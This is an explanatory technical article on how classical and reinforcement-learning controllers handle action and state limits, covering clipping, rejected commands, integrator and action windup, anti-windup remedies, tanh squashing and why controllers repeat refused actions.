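# How classical and learned controllers handle forbidden actions and state limits

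## Controllers, limits and what happens to a forbidden command

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system, called the plant, and sends it commands to bring it to a target or keep it there. In a car's cruise control, the plant is the car, the measurement is its speed, and the command sets the engine's power. The command at one moment is called the action, or control input. The state is the set of quantities, such as position and speed, that together with future actions determine how the plant will move. Basing each action on a new measurement is called feedback, and it lets the controller correct for a hill or headwind that changes the car's speed.

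Every plant has limits. A motor can deliver only so much torque, and an oven must stay below the temperature at which its parts fail. Controllers behave very differently at these limits. Some bring the plant to rest just inside the limit, short of the goal. Others keep sending the same useless command, or drive the plant into a state from which no command can recover it. The outcome depends partly on how the controller was designed or trained, and partly on what the surrounding equipment does with a forbidden command.

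### Designed and trained controllers

The proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller computes its action from the error e, the gap between target and measurement, as u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt. The first term reacts to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. PID needs no model of the plant, and El Mabsout notes in *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2022) that it is by far the most widely used model-free controller. El Mabsout also classes it as myopic, because it makes no predictions and its formula includes no limits.

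The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, starts from a linear model of the plant, x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·u_k, and minimises the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the penalty for distance from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the solution for an infinite time horizon as u = −Kx, where K is a fixed matrix that the designer computes once. This calculation cannot include hard limits, because a quadratic penalty rises smoothly and no choice of Q and R makes it zero up to a limit and infinite just beyond. Skarin, Eker and colleagues (2019), in *An assisting Model Predictive Controller approach to Control over the Cloud*, warn that LQR may therefore demand very large commands or force the plant into states from which it cannot recover. Designers work around this by narrowing the range of targets or adjusting Q and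 R.

Reinforcement learning replaces the design calculation with trial and error; Recht treats it as optimal control for a plant whose dynamics are unknown. The learner, or agent, tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. Five terms recur:

- A Markov decision process describes the task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward.
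- The reward is a number that scores the immediate outcome of an action.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies k steps further on to γᵏ of its size.
- The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.
- A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the expected total rises, which in practice makes actions that led to high totals more probable.

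Classical and learned control describe much the same loop in different words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) pairs policy with controller, environment with plant, observation with measurement, and reward with error or cost function. After training, a policy with frozen parameters is a feedback controller like any other, though its formula may have millions of terms.

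### Limits on actions and limits on states

An action limit bounds the command, and a state limit bounds the condition of the plant. In El Mabsout's example of an oven, the heater setting's range of 0 to 1 is an action limit. The requirement that the temperature always stay below 400 °F is a state limit, which divides all states into a safe and an unsafe set. The two kinds of limit are not always separate, because the permitted range of actions may depend on the state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, mentions motors whose available torque falls as the joint turns faster.

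Limits also differ in how strictly they bind. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. A hard limit holds at every moment. A probabilistic limit holds at each moment with at least a stated probability. A soft limit only discourages violation, either by penalizing the excess or by keeping the expected total of some measure of violation below a threshold.

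The weaker levels permit more violations than they may appear to. If an oven stays below 400 °F with probability 0.99 at each of 100 moments, and the moments are independent, it stays below the limit at all of them only 37% of the time. A budget limits the average, so if each overheated run counts as 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, a controller that overheats the oven once in a hundred runs meets it exactly.

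Brunke and colleagues observe that, in practice, action limits are typically hard while state limits may be soft. A motor at full torque can give no more, whatever the penalty, so Lee advises keeping actuator limits hard in any optimisation. Lee adds that softening a collision limit changes what counts as a solution. For state limits, the choice depends on how much harm a single violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a road collision or a breach of an aircraft's attitude limits. It accepts soft limits for preferences, for exploration in simulation and for small overshoots from which the plant can recover.

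According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), soft limits require no explicit model of the plant, because the agent learns about safety from experience. This is a large practical advantage, but that experience includes violations, since nothing bars the agent from any action or state while it learns.

### A cart that can no longer stop

A cart runs along a straight track towards an end stop at 10 m, and it can accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s². Its position is x metres, its speed towards the end stop is v metres per second, and its acceleration is a m/s². The action limit is −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 and the state limit is x ≤ 10.

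Under full braking the cart stops after v/2 seconds and covers v·(v/2) − ½·2·(v/2)² = v²/4 metres. It therefore needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and 4 m from 4 m/s.

When the cart is at 7 m and moving at 4 m/s, it is within every limit, since it is 3 m short of the end stop and its whole range of accelerations is available. But full braking would bring it to rest only at 11 m, so it reaches the end stop one second later, still moving at 2 m/s. To stop in time from 4 m/s, it had to start braking by 6 m, a point it passed a quarter of a second ago if it was coasting. Lee does the same calculation for a cart approaching a wall at 1 m/s with the same brakes. That cart needs 0.25 m to stop, so if only 0.15 m remains, no permitted action preserves the clearance.

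The states from which the cart can still stop in time satisfy

x + v²/4 ≤ 10 for v ≥ 0.

When the cart is moving away from the end stop, x ≤ 10 is enough. These states form an invariant set, meaning that from each of them some allowed sequence of actions keeps the cart within its limits for ever. The sum x + v²/4 changes at the rate v + (v/2)·a = v·(1 + a/2), which is zero under full braking. A cart that starts with the sum at or below 10 can therefore keep it there until it stops, and then stay put. No permitted action makes the rate negative while the cart is moving forward, so if the sum starts above 10, x is above 10 when the speed reaches zero. The inequality therefore excludes only states from which the cart cannot stop within the limit.

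Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the general form of the stopping distance, v² divided by twice the maximum deceleration. They also point out that the position limit alone is not invariant. A cart standing still at 10 m stays within the limit, but a cart at 10 m with any forward speed will cross it because its braking is limited.

The derivation shows how a state limit turns into forbidden actions. At 6 m and 4 m/s the sum is exactly 10, and every action except full braking makes it rise. Coasting (a = 0) is therefore forbidden here, even though it is in the middle of the actuator's range and is harmless at 2 m.

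An action limit requires neither a model of the cart nor a forecast. The controller, or a single line of code after it, compares the command with 2 and −2. A state limit is harder because the present action barely affects the next position. If the controller sends a command every 0.1 s, the next position is x + 0.1v + 0.005a. At 4 m/s, the speed carries the cart forward by 0.4 m, while the action changes its position by at most 0.01 m either way. A check only one sample ahead would let the cart coast until about 9.6 m, and even with full braking from there it would hit at 3.8 m/s. A useful forecast has to cover the braking time, which from 4 m/s is 2 s, or 20 samples.

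A classical designer can supply that foresight with a forecast or with the inequality above. A learned policy has to acquire it in training, where the discount factor matters. A cart that coasts from 6 m at 4 m/s reaches the end stop ten samples later. When the agent decides to coast, a penalty ten steps away counts for about a third of its full size with γ = 0.9 and nine tenths with γ = 0.99.

Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If worn brakes slow the cart at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 4 m/s grows to 5 m, and a cart that starts braking at 6 m hits the end stop at about 1.8 m/s. The cart is also an unusually easy case for computing invariant sets, a task Chen and colleagues call "notoriously difficult". The standard numerical tool for general nonlinear plants typically fails beyond four state variables, and a robot arm with six joints has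 twelve.

LQR on the same cart accounts for neither limit. Suppose the cart starts at rest at 0 m with a target of 9.7 m, and the cost function weights squared distance from the target and squared acceleration equally, with no penalty on speed. In continuous time the optimal law is a = (9.7 − x) − √2·v. Its first command is 9.7 m/s², almost five times what the cart can deliver. A cart that could deliver this acceleration would overshoot by 4.3% and reach 10.1 m, beyond the end stop. Making the weight on acceleration about 24 times larger reduces the first command to 2 m/s² but leaves the overshoot at 4.3%, so the designer must also penalize speed. This tuning suits only this starting point, because the law is linear and starting twice as far away doubles the first command.

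### Four fates of a forbidden command

A command passes through software, drives and protective devices before it moves anything. If the command is forbidden, the equipment clips it, rejects it, replaces it or ends the run. The feedback to the controller differs from case to case. A controller with fixed gains or frozen parameters can respond only to its inputs, whereas a training algorithm can also use records that the policy never receives.

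Clipping replaces an out-of-range command with the nearest allowed value, so LQR's command of 9.7 m/s² reaches the cart as 2 m/s². When the actuator itself clips the command because it has reached its physical limit, this is called saturation. The controller can measure that the cart accelerates less than commanded, but it has no direct evidence of clipping unless it also receives the delivered value. Without that feedback, a PID controller's integral term can keep growing while the actuator is at its limit, a fault known as windup. A designer can also build the range into a learned policy, so its commands never need clipping. In Lee's version, the policy draws an unrestricted number z and applies the hyperbolic tangent to it. For the cart, this gives a = 2·tanh(z), which always lies between −2 and 2.

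Rejection discards the command, as when a motor drive ignores a start signal while a safety guard is open. The device's designer decides what happens in the meantime, such as holding the last accepted command or falling back to zero. Lee cautions that holding the last command is not a safe fallback in general. For example, with the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s, holding a command to coast ends in a collision.

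The controller may observe an error code, if the device sends one and an engineer has connected it. Otherwise it observes only that the plant behaves as if the command had never been sent. If the device holds the last accepted command, the cart's next move depends on that command, so a learning agent can't predict the move from position and speed alone. Lee handles missing information of this kind by adding quantities such as the previous control to the state.

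In replacement, another component computes a different command and sends it instead. Sherifi proposes a monitor for aircraft that switches from the learned controller to a backup when it detects unsafe behaviour. A safety filter makes smaller corrections, often substituting the nearest safe command. Unlike clipping to a fixed range, replacement can depend on the plant's state. For example, a command to coast passes unchanged at 2 m but becomes full braking at 6 m and 4 m/s. The controller then observes motion that its own command would not have produced. The designer chooses whether the controller also receives the executed command, and during training this choice determines whether the learner stores that command or its own with the reward.

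The most drastic response is to end the run. In operation, a protective device trips and shuts the plant down, and the controller cannot act on the plant until someone restarts it. In training, the simulator stops the episode, for instance when x passes 10. The learning algorithm receives the last state, a marker that the episode is over and any final reward the designer set for that outcome. It receives no rewards for the steps that would have followed, so how much it loses by hitting the end stop depends on what those rewards would have been.

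## Commands beyond the actuator's range

Clipping disturbs the plant less than rejection or shutdown does, but it can still cause lasting problems. In *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) write clipping as a function sat(u) that equals u inside the actuator's range, u_max for any larger command and u_min for any smaller one. If the upper limit is 2, commands of 3 and 300 act on the plant identically, so a quantity inside the controller can keep growing with no measurable effect. This quantity is the integral of the error in a PID controller and the average action in a policy under training, where it grows over many network updates.

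### Integrator windup

Saturation breaks the feedback loop because a larger command no longer affects the next measurement. Lawrence and colleagues describe this as open-loop operation, in which the integral keeps accumulating error without slowing, and this can destabilize the system.

An oven under pure integral control shows how long the recovery can take. The controller computes the command u = 0.5·∫e dt, and the heater delivers at most 2 units of power. If the oven is 1 degree too cold for 20 s, the command rises by 0.5 per second. It reaches 2 after 4 s, when the heater is at full power, and continues to 10 by the end of the 20 s. If the oven then becomes half a degree too hot, the command falls by 0.25 per second and takes 32 s to drop back to 2. The heater runs at full power for those 32 s, even though the oven is already too hot.

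Holding the error at half a degree is a simplification. In a real oven, full power would push the temperature further above the target, and the larger error would shrink the integral sooner. Either way, the integral collected 16 degree-seconds of error between 4 s and 20 s that had no effect on the heater, and the error above the target must add up to the same amount before the power starts to fall, whether as half a degree for 32 s or 4 degrees for 4 s. In a full PID controller, the proportional and derivative terms can bring the command back into range earlier because they respond to the present error and its rate of change.

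According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, windup is the most frequently documented fault of integral action in buildings. Windup can occur when a controller stays active while the plant is off. The error persists, the integral grows, and after the restart it holds the valve at its limit and causes a sustained overshoot. In robots, targets often jump and loads change, so *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) treats windup as "a routine operating condition". Any controller with an integrator can wind up, as an LQR with added integral action did in a test on an underwater vehicle.

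### Anti-windup

Both standard remedies act on the integral term, I. The controller computes the command v, and the actuator delivers the command u.

Conditional integration stops the integral when more of it would be useless:

dI/dt = 0 if v is at or beyond a limit and the error would push it further; otherwise dI/dt = K_i·e.

In the oven, I stops at 2 after 4 s. When the error changes sign at 20 s, I starts to fall immediately, and the heater's power falls with it. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) describes a simpler rule, which stops the integral from accumulating once the command reaches a bound, without checking the direction of the error. That is enough when a proportional term can bring the command back into range. A pure integral controller has no such term, so if one sampling step carries I to 2.05,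 the simpler rule can freeze it there permanently.

Back-calculation lets the integral run but feeds the clipped-off part of the command back into it:

dI/dt = K_i·e + (u − v)/T_t.

When the command v is within the actuator's range, the actuator output u equals v and the extra term is zero. When v exceeds the upper limit, the term is negative and pulls the integral term I down. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, calls the difference v − u the control deficiency. The tracking time constant T_t sets how strongly this deficiency acts on I. Lawrence and colleagues use the inverse of T_t, ρ, and trace the method to Fertik and Ross in 1967.

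With T_t = 1 s, the oven's integral term stops rising at 2.5, where the two parts of the formula cancel. After the error changes sign, the command is back in range within 1.1 s. With T_t = 10 s, the correction is weaker and the recovery is slower.

| Method | Integral term after 20 s | Delay before heater power falls |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-windup | 10 | 32 s |
| Back-calculation, T_t = 10 s | 6.0 | 9.5 s |
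| Back-calculation, T_t = 1 s | 2.5 | 1.1 s |
| Conditional integration | 2 | none |

Back-calculation requires u, which the controller can measure at the actuator or compute from a copy of the limits in software. Computing it is cheaper, but if a worn heater delivers at most 1.5 units while the software still assumes a limit of 2, the integral can wind up when the command is between 1.5 and 2.

The review of heating and ventilation control in buildings reports a preference for the simpler method of disabling the controller whenever the plant is off. In the review's simulation, this worked practically as well as back-calculation. Another common remedy uses proportional action alone until the plant has been running for some time.

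Lawrence and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune the anti-windup gain ρ along with the three PID gains, treating the PID controller followed by sat(u) as a very small neural network with these four gains as its weights. If the command never leaves its range, the accumulated deficiency is zero, so ρ has no effect and the algorithm never changes it. A small change in ρ also has no effect during saturation, because sat(u) is flat there. The algorithm learns about ρ only when the command is back in range but the accumulated deficiency still affects it, so training has to include target changes large enough to saturate the actuator. In their simulations the target usually stepped from 1 to 1.5, but in about a tenth of the episodes it stepped to 3.

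### Action windup

A typical policy network contains no integrator, so nothing accumulates in it once its parameters are frozen. During training, however, the effects of updates accumulate. Many training algorithms for continuous actions draw the action from a Gaussian distribution, a = μ(s) + σ·z, where the network computes the mean μ from the state s, σ is the spread and z is random noise. The noise makes the agent try different actions. Because a Gaussian has no bounds, the simulator clips samples outside the allowed range.

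*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, 2021) described how this arrangement can go wrong and named the fault action windup. Suppose the upper limit is 1 and full power is the best action in some state. Every sample above 1 reaches the plant as 1 and earns the same reward on average, while samples below 1 earn less. The policy gradient makes the better-rewarded samples more probable, which raises the mean. Raising the mean further once it has passed 1 still helps a little, because fewer samples then fall below 1. Lowering it again never increases the reward, since means of 1.6 and 16 both deliver full power.

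When the policy's mean action is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the actuator's limit of 1.0 is three standard deviations below the mean, and only about 0.1% of samples (one in 740) fall within the range. Later in training, the best action in this state may change, for instance because the policy has improved elsewhere and the plant now arrives faster. If the new best action is 0.5, the agent has to try actions near 0.5 to discover this. A sample of 0.5 or less is at least 5.5 standard deviations below the mean and occurs about once in 50 million draws, so the agent has effectively stopped exploring in this state.

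Integrator windup and action windup have the same cause: a quantity that can grow past the limit without any effect on the plant. The oven's integral starts to unwind as soon as the error changes sign, although slowly, but a drifted mean may never unwind, because the agent no longer draws the samples that could correct it. Any drift left when training ends stays in the frozen parameters.

The flat reward beyond the limit is enough to explain the drift, whether or not the gradient is biased. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trained a legged robot to ride a skateboard, attributes the drift to a biased gradient. It also describes a feedback loop in which a wider spread produces more out-of-range samples, which widen the spread further. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, had already treated the usual gradient estimate as unbiased when the reward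 depends only on the clipped action and the algorithm records the action it sampled. The clipping then counts as part of the plant. Williams and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes biased if the algorithm records the clipped action instead.

Most of a trained policy's mean commands can lie outside the actuator's range. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. After training, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. Recomputing the commands for the same states without noise lowered the share only to 84%, and 82% of the means lay outside the allowed range. Changes to the simulated muscle dynamics made almost no difference.

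A policy can score well even when many of its sampled actions fall outside the actuator's range, so an engineer who looks only at the score would miss the fault. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), about 73% of the actions that a Gaussian PPO policy sampled along one trajectory were out of range. The policy averaged 897 points, against 913 for a policy that could only sample valid actions, and this difference was smaller than the spread between episodes.

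The way an algorithm fits the Gaussian can also put samples beyond a limit. In *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gaussian to a target distribution concentrated near a limit of −1. A standard criterion, which mainly penalizes the Gaussian for missing parts of the target, produced a wide Gaussian with much of its probability beyond the limit. A criterion that penalizes mismatches in both directions kept more of the probability within the limit and roughly doubled the reward.

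### A penalty on the mean

Williams and colleagues took their remedy from classical anti-windup. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = (usual policy gradient loss) + c · average of max(|μ| − 1, 0)².

The penalty is zero when the mean is between −1 and 1 and rises smoothly outside that range. For a mean of 1.6 it is 0.36. It pushes an out-of-range mean back toward the range, which the reward does not do. Outside the range, |μ| − 1 is the gap between the mean and its clipped value, so it corresponds to the control deficiency in back-calculation, and the weight c acts similarly to 1/T_t.

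A fixed weight would be hard to choose, because the outward push varies during training. The algorithm therefore adjusts c at every gradient step. It computes the average penalty d and compares it with a target:

- If d is more than 1.5 times the target, c doubles.
- If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, c halves.
- Otherwise c stays the same.

Williams and colleagues started the penalty slightly inside the limit, at 0.9, and set the target to 0.01. With a single action, a mean of exactly 1 in every state meets this target. A mean of 1.6 in every state gives a penalty of 0.49, or 49 times the target, so the weight doubles at each step until the mean moves back.

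The method was tested on a simulated space shuttle gliding back into the atmosphere. The policy had to cover as much latitude as possible, respect limits on heating and flight path, and arrive at a given altitude, speed and angle. From the standard starting point, the policy trained with the penalty covered 29.96° of latitude, compared with 24.72° for the one trained without it. A conventional numerical optimizer reached 32.19°, so the penalty recovered about 70% of the shortfall. From 1,000 randomly varied starting points, the policy trained with the penalty always met the required final conditions, while the other missed them seven times. Without the penalty, the policy's mean command drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never returned. The results cover only one trained policy per variant, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

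In *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) applied a similar penalty to actor–critic algorithms, in which one network (the critic) estimates Q-values and the policy network (the actor) adjusts its actions to raise the estimate. Small changes in the actor's output do not change a clipped action, so the actor receives no gradient information about the clipping. Di Natale and colleagues added (λ/2)·(proposed action − applied action)² to the actor's loss. They tested this on simulated room heating, with simple rules that narrowed the permitted heating power as the room became too warm or too cold. Agents with the rules and the penalty reached good policies up to six or seven times faster than ordinary agents.

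They also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward, which changes what the critic learns as well. One agent trained this way got the best score of the first 500 training epochs, but another, with the strictest rules, got the worst. Putting the penalty in the actor's loss gave more consistent results.

### What the clipped-action policy gradient corrects

Fujita and Maeda's method addresses a different weakness, the noise in the gradient. In the usual estimate for a Gaussian policy, each sampled action a shifts the mean μ in proportion to its return multiplied by (a − μ)/σ². With a mean of 1, a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and an upper limit of 1, samples of 1.05 and 1.45 both reach the plant as 1 and have the same expected return, but their factors are 1.25 and 11.25. This difference adds noise to the gradient without giving any information about which action is better.

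The factor is the derivative of the logarithm of the sample's probability density. The clipped-action policy gradient replaces that logarithm for samples outside the range. With π(a) for the density and Π(x) for the probability that a sample is at most x, it uses

- log Π(u_min) if the sample is at or below the lower limit,
- log π(a) if it is inside the range,
- log(1 − Π(u_max)) if it is at or above the upper limit.

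All samples beyond a given limit now receive the same factor. In the example, 1.05 and 1.45 both receive about 4, the average of the usual factor over all samples above 1. Fujita and Maeda prove that this change leaves the expected gradient the same and never increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

Against action windup, the method makes a mean near the limit easier to train but provides no force to bring back one that has already drifted. With the mean at 1.6 and a spread of 0.2, the usual factor has a typical size of 5 and a random sign, while the corrected factor is 0.02 for every sample above the limit. Nearly all the movement of a drifted mean under the usual factor is therefore random, and the method removes most of that randomness. It keeps the small outward push because that push is part of the true gradient.

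Fujita and Maeda compared the two estimates on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs per combination of task and algorithm. By their reported p-values, the new estimate improved learning significantly on seven tasks with PPO and four with trust region policy optimization, although their text gives the counts as three and seven. In the other cases it made little difference. The advantage shrank when few samples fell outside the range and, on a simple test problem, when each update used many samples.

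### Why tanh squashing does not stop the drift

Building the range into the policy with a = tanh(z) removes the need for clipping, but the drift can continue in z, which is unrestricted. Williams and colleagues point out that z can grow without bound while having no further effect on the action. For example, z = 3 gives an action of 0.995 and z = 6 gives 0.99999, which have practically the same effect on the plant and the reward.

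A policy can be slow to return from the flat ends of the tanh curve. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which computes each action a as the tanh of a value z, multiplies the critic's signal by the slope of the curve, 1 − a², before the signal reaches the mean of z. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, gives the slope as 0.19 for an action of 0.9 and 0.02 for an action of 0.99. At z = 3, it is 0.01. Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, found actions concentrated in this flat region in about 40% of SAC's training steps on a simulated running task.

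The weak signal from tanh can still be better than none. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a type of policy that turns random inputs directly into actions. When this policy had many random inputs and no tanh, many of its actions hit the limits and training often failed. Lakhani and colleagues used layer normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer of the network, to try to keep their policy from getting stuck at its action bounds.

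He and colleagues replaced clipping with tanh in their walking task and found that the outcome depended on the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random a distribution is, and many algorithms reward it to keep the agent exploring. If the algorithm computes the entropy of z, before the tanh, the bonus depends only on the spread, so it always favours a wider spread and doesn't directly push the mean. If the algorithm computes the entropy of the action, after the tanh, the bonus falls when actions cluster near a limit, so it also pushes the mean away from the limits. He and colleagues trained three policies with each version of the bonus and three without a bonus.

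| Entropy bonus | Commands near a limit | Same, with noise removed | Return with noise | Return without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed before tanh | 71% | 61% | 13,829 | 899 |
| None | 30% | 26% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Computed after tanh | 19% | 12% | 15,539 | 5,001 |

The first row confirms that tanh alone does not keep a policy away from its limits. SAC computes entropy after the tanh, so its resistance to drift comes at least partly from the entropy bonus. The last column matters for deployment because engineers often switch off the noise after training and use the mean alone. The policies trained with the bonus computed before the tanh lost almost all of their return without the noise, because they had come to depend on it to produce workable commands.

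He and colleagues also separated the gradient late in training into the part due to reward and the part due to entropy. They found no strong, general outward push from the reward, which had a mixed effect on the means and tended to move them slightly outward in some cases. The large drift in action windup can thus result from a weak push that acts unopposed for a long time.

A direct penalty can keep means away from the limits about as effectively as an entropy bonus can. In a second task, where a simulated dog had to stand up, penalizing the squared mean of z reduced the share of means near a limit from 22% to 1.6%, compared with 1.9% for the entropy bonus. But the average return was lower with the penalty (465) than with the bonus (594), which also kept the spread wider. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference in return is less certain than the difference in the means.

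### When full power is the right answer

Frequent commands at the limits are not necessarily a sign of windup. Suppose the cart from the previous section has to travel from rest at 0 m to rest at 9.7 m as fast as possible. The fastest plan is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the first 4.85 m and then brake at 2 m/s², which takes 4.4 s. Accelerating or braking more gently at any point would make the trip longer. Control that uses only the two extremes is called bang-bang control.

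Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use a result from optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle, to explain when it is optimal. They consider plants on which the action has a proportional effect, so that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a. At each moment the best action maximizes p·g(s)·a − c(a), where p is the value of a small change in the state and c(a) is the cost of the action. Three cost functions lead to different behaviour:

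- With no cost, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. The sign of p·g(s) determines which end.
- With a cost of |a|, similar to fuel consumption, the best action is full power one way, full power the other way or zero.
- With a cost of a², similar to energy, the best action is p·g(s)/2 as long as that lies within the range, so intermediate commands are normal.

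The first two rules leave the action undetermined at the exact points where the preference switches.

Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy in four training algorithms with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action. On most of their eight simulated tasks, six of which had no action penalty, it performed about as well as the original. The Gaussian policies often ended up choosing the extremes too. On a task with an action penalty, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, the restricted policy succeeded but kept incurring penalties for full-power corrections when small ones would have been enough. Such simulations omit effects that matter on real hardware, such as energy use and wear from constant switching. An action penalty can represent these effects, but Seyde and colleagues found that it can also discourage a Gaussian policy from exploring.

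Good bang-bang control differs from windup in its ability to switch. Shamass tested this on a simulated cart that had to reach a target position and stop in minimum time. The controller lost one point per time step. An ordinary SAC policy averaged −31.6 over ten training runs, against −30.3 for a hand-calibrated bang-bang controller, so the flat ends of the tanh curve had hardly limited its performance. Shamass then added a term to the loss that passed the critic's signal to the mean without the weakening factor 1 − a². The share of commands at or above 90% of the limit rose from 32% to 99%, and the score fell to −195.5. The modified policy reached the target in only 2% of the tests. It used full power nearly all the time, as the optimal controller does, but did not reverse at the right moment.

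A mean somewhat beyond the limit can be useful in training. Fujita and Maeda note that a clipped Gaussian can produce the limit with high probability when its mean lies further out. With a spread of 0.2, a mean of 1.4 delivers exactly full power in 98% of samples. A beta distribution, which covers only the allowed range, has to become almost deterministic to concentrate its samples so close to the limit. But a mean too far beyond the limit stops the agent from trying other actions in states where one would be better.

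The two conditions can produce the same commands, so an engineer needs other evidence to tell them apart. The unclipped means show how far the policy has drifted, and a second policy that cannot leave the range shows whether the task rewards saturation. He and colleagues made that comparison on the walking task. A policy with a beta distribution sent 15% of its commands close to a limit, compared with 89% for the clipped Gaussian. It also earned a higher average return, 13,698 against 12,389, so walking well in that simulation did not require muscles that were almost always fully on or fully off.

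## Why controllers repeat an action that has been refused

A rejected command, unlike a clipped one, may leave the plant's state unchanged. Suppose the cart stands at 0 m with its target at 9.7 m, and the motor drive ignores every command because a safety guard is open. The LQR law from the first section computes 9.7 m/s² from the cart's position and speed. The drive discards the command, so the position and speed stay the same, and the law computes 9.7 m/s² again every 0.1 s until the guard is closed.

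A controller u = π(o) that computes its action from the current observation o alone, without memory or randomness, repeats a refused action if the refusal leaves o unchanged. This holds for both an LQR gain matrix and a frozen policy network. The repetition can end only when something outside the controller changes the observation. For example, if a cart is already rolling when its drive refuses a command, the cart's position changes and the next command may differ.

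A PID controller's integral term accumulates past error, but while the guard is open and the drive does not respond, the integral only winds up, so the controller keeps increasing the same command.

Repeating a refused action is sometimes the right response. If an open guard is blocking the cart, LQR keeps sending commands, so the cart starts on the next command after someone closes the guard. A controller that had stopped sending commands would need a restart. Repetition becomes a fault when the action will be refused until the state changes, as when a robot keeps pushing at a locked door.

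Trained policies fall into this loop too. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value of every action, to name the item of clothing in a picture. The network lost one point for each wrong guess and then had to label the same picture again. On new pictures, the trained policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two modified versions did better, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

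All three versions performed equally well on the training pictures. An agent that can name every training picture never needs a second guess during training, so the best policy for the training set contains no rule for what to do after a mistake, and more training on the same pictures would not have added one.

### What breaks the loop

A controller that chooses actions with some randomness will eventually try something other than the refused action. If it picks the refused action with probability p, it needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to pick a different one, which is 10 attempts for p = 0.9 and 1,000 for p = 0.999. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) describes a task in which the best memoryless policy is random. In each state, a different action leads onward and all others leave the state unchanged, but the agent cannot tell the states apart. An agent that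 always picks the same action gets stuck in every state but one, while an agent that picks uniformly at random eventually leaves any state.

When commands are continuous, the noise added to them may be too small to get the controller out of a loop of refused commands. A drive that ignores a command of 9.7 m/s² because the guard is open also ignores 9.6 and 9.8. If engineers switch the noise off for deployment, a loop that never lasted long in the simulator can become permanent.

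**A refusal signal** changes the observation even when the plant has not moved. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the example of a policy that tries to stay where it is unless it observes FAIL, in which case it tries to move left. Although this policy has no memory or randomness, it does not repeat the failed action. But a single yes-or-no signal offers only one alternative. If the device also refuses the second action, the policy observes "same state, FAIL" again and repeats that action. A network can learn to respond to the signal only if it receives the signal as an input during training.

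A controller that remembers which actions were refused can rule them out. If at least one of n possible actions is allowed, the controller finds an allowed one after at most n − 1 refusals. The memory has to expire at some point, because a controller that rules out "start" while a machine's guard is open must be able to try it again later.

**A retry limit** is a counter outside the controller that forces a different action, stops the machine or calls a person after a set number of identical refusals. It works with any controller, including a frozen network. The limit should be high enough to allow for temporary refusals and failures. If a robot's grasp slips in three attempts out of ten, independently each time, three attempts in a row fail only 2.7% of the time. A limit of three would rarely abandon a grasp that could have worked, and would waste only three attempts on an impossible one.

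### What Q-learning learns from a refusal

An agent that is still learning could find out that refused actions are useless. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, is surprisingly slow to do so. After each step it moves its estimate for the action a in the state s toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, ·),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions available there. A rejected action earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged, so r = 0 and s′ = s. The target becomes

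Q(s, forbidden) = γ · max Q(s, ·).

If the best action in the state is worth 1, the forbidden action is worth 0.99 when γ = 0.99 and 0.999 when γ = 0.999. These values are correct for an agent that makes the mistake once and acts perfectly afterwards, since it loses only one step. But a policy that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will, if it chooses the forbidden action once, keep choosing it at every later step and receive no reward.

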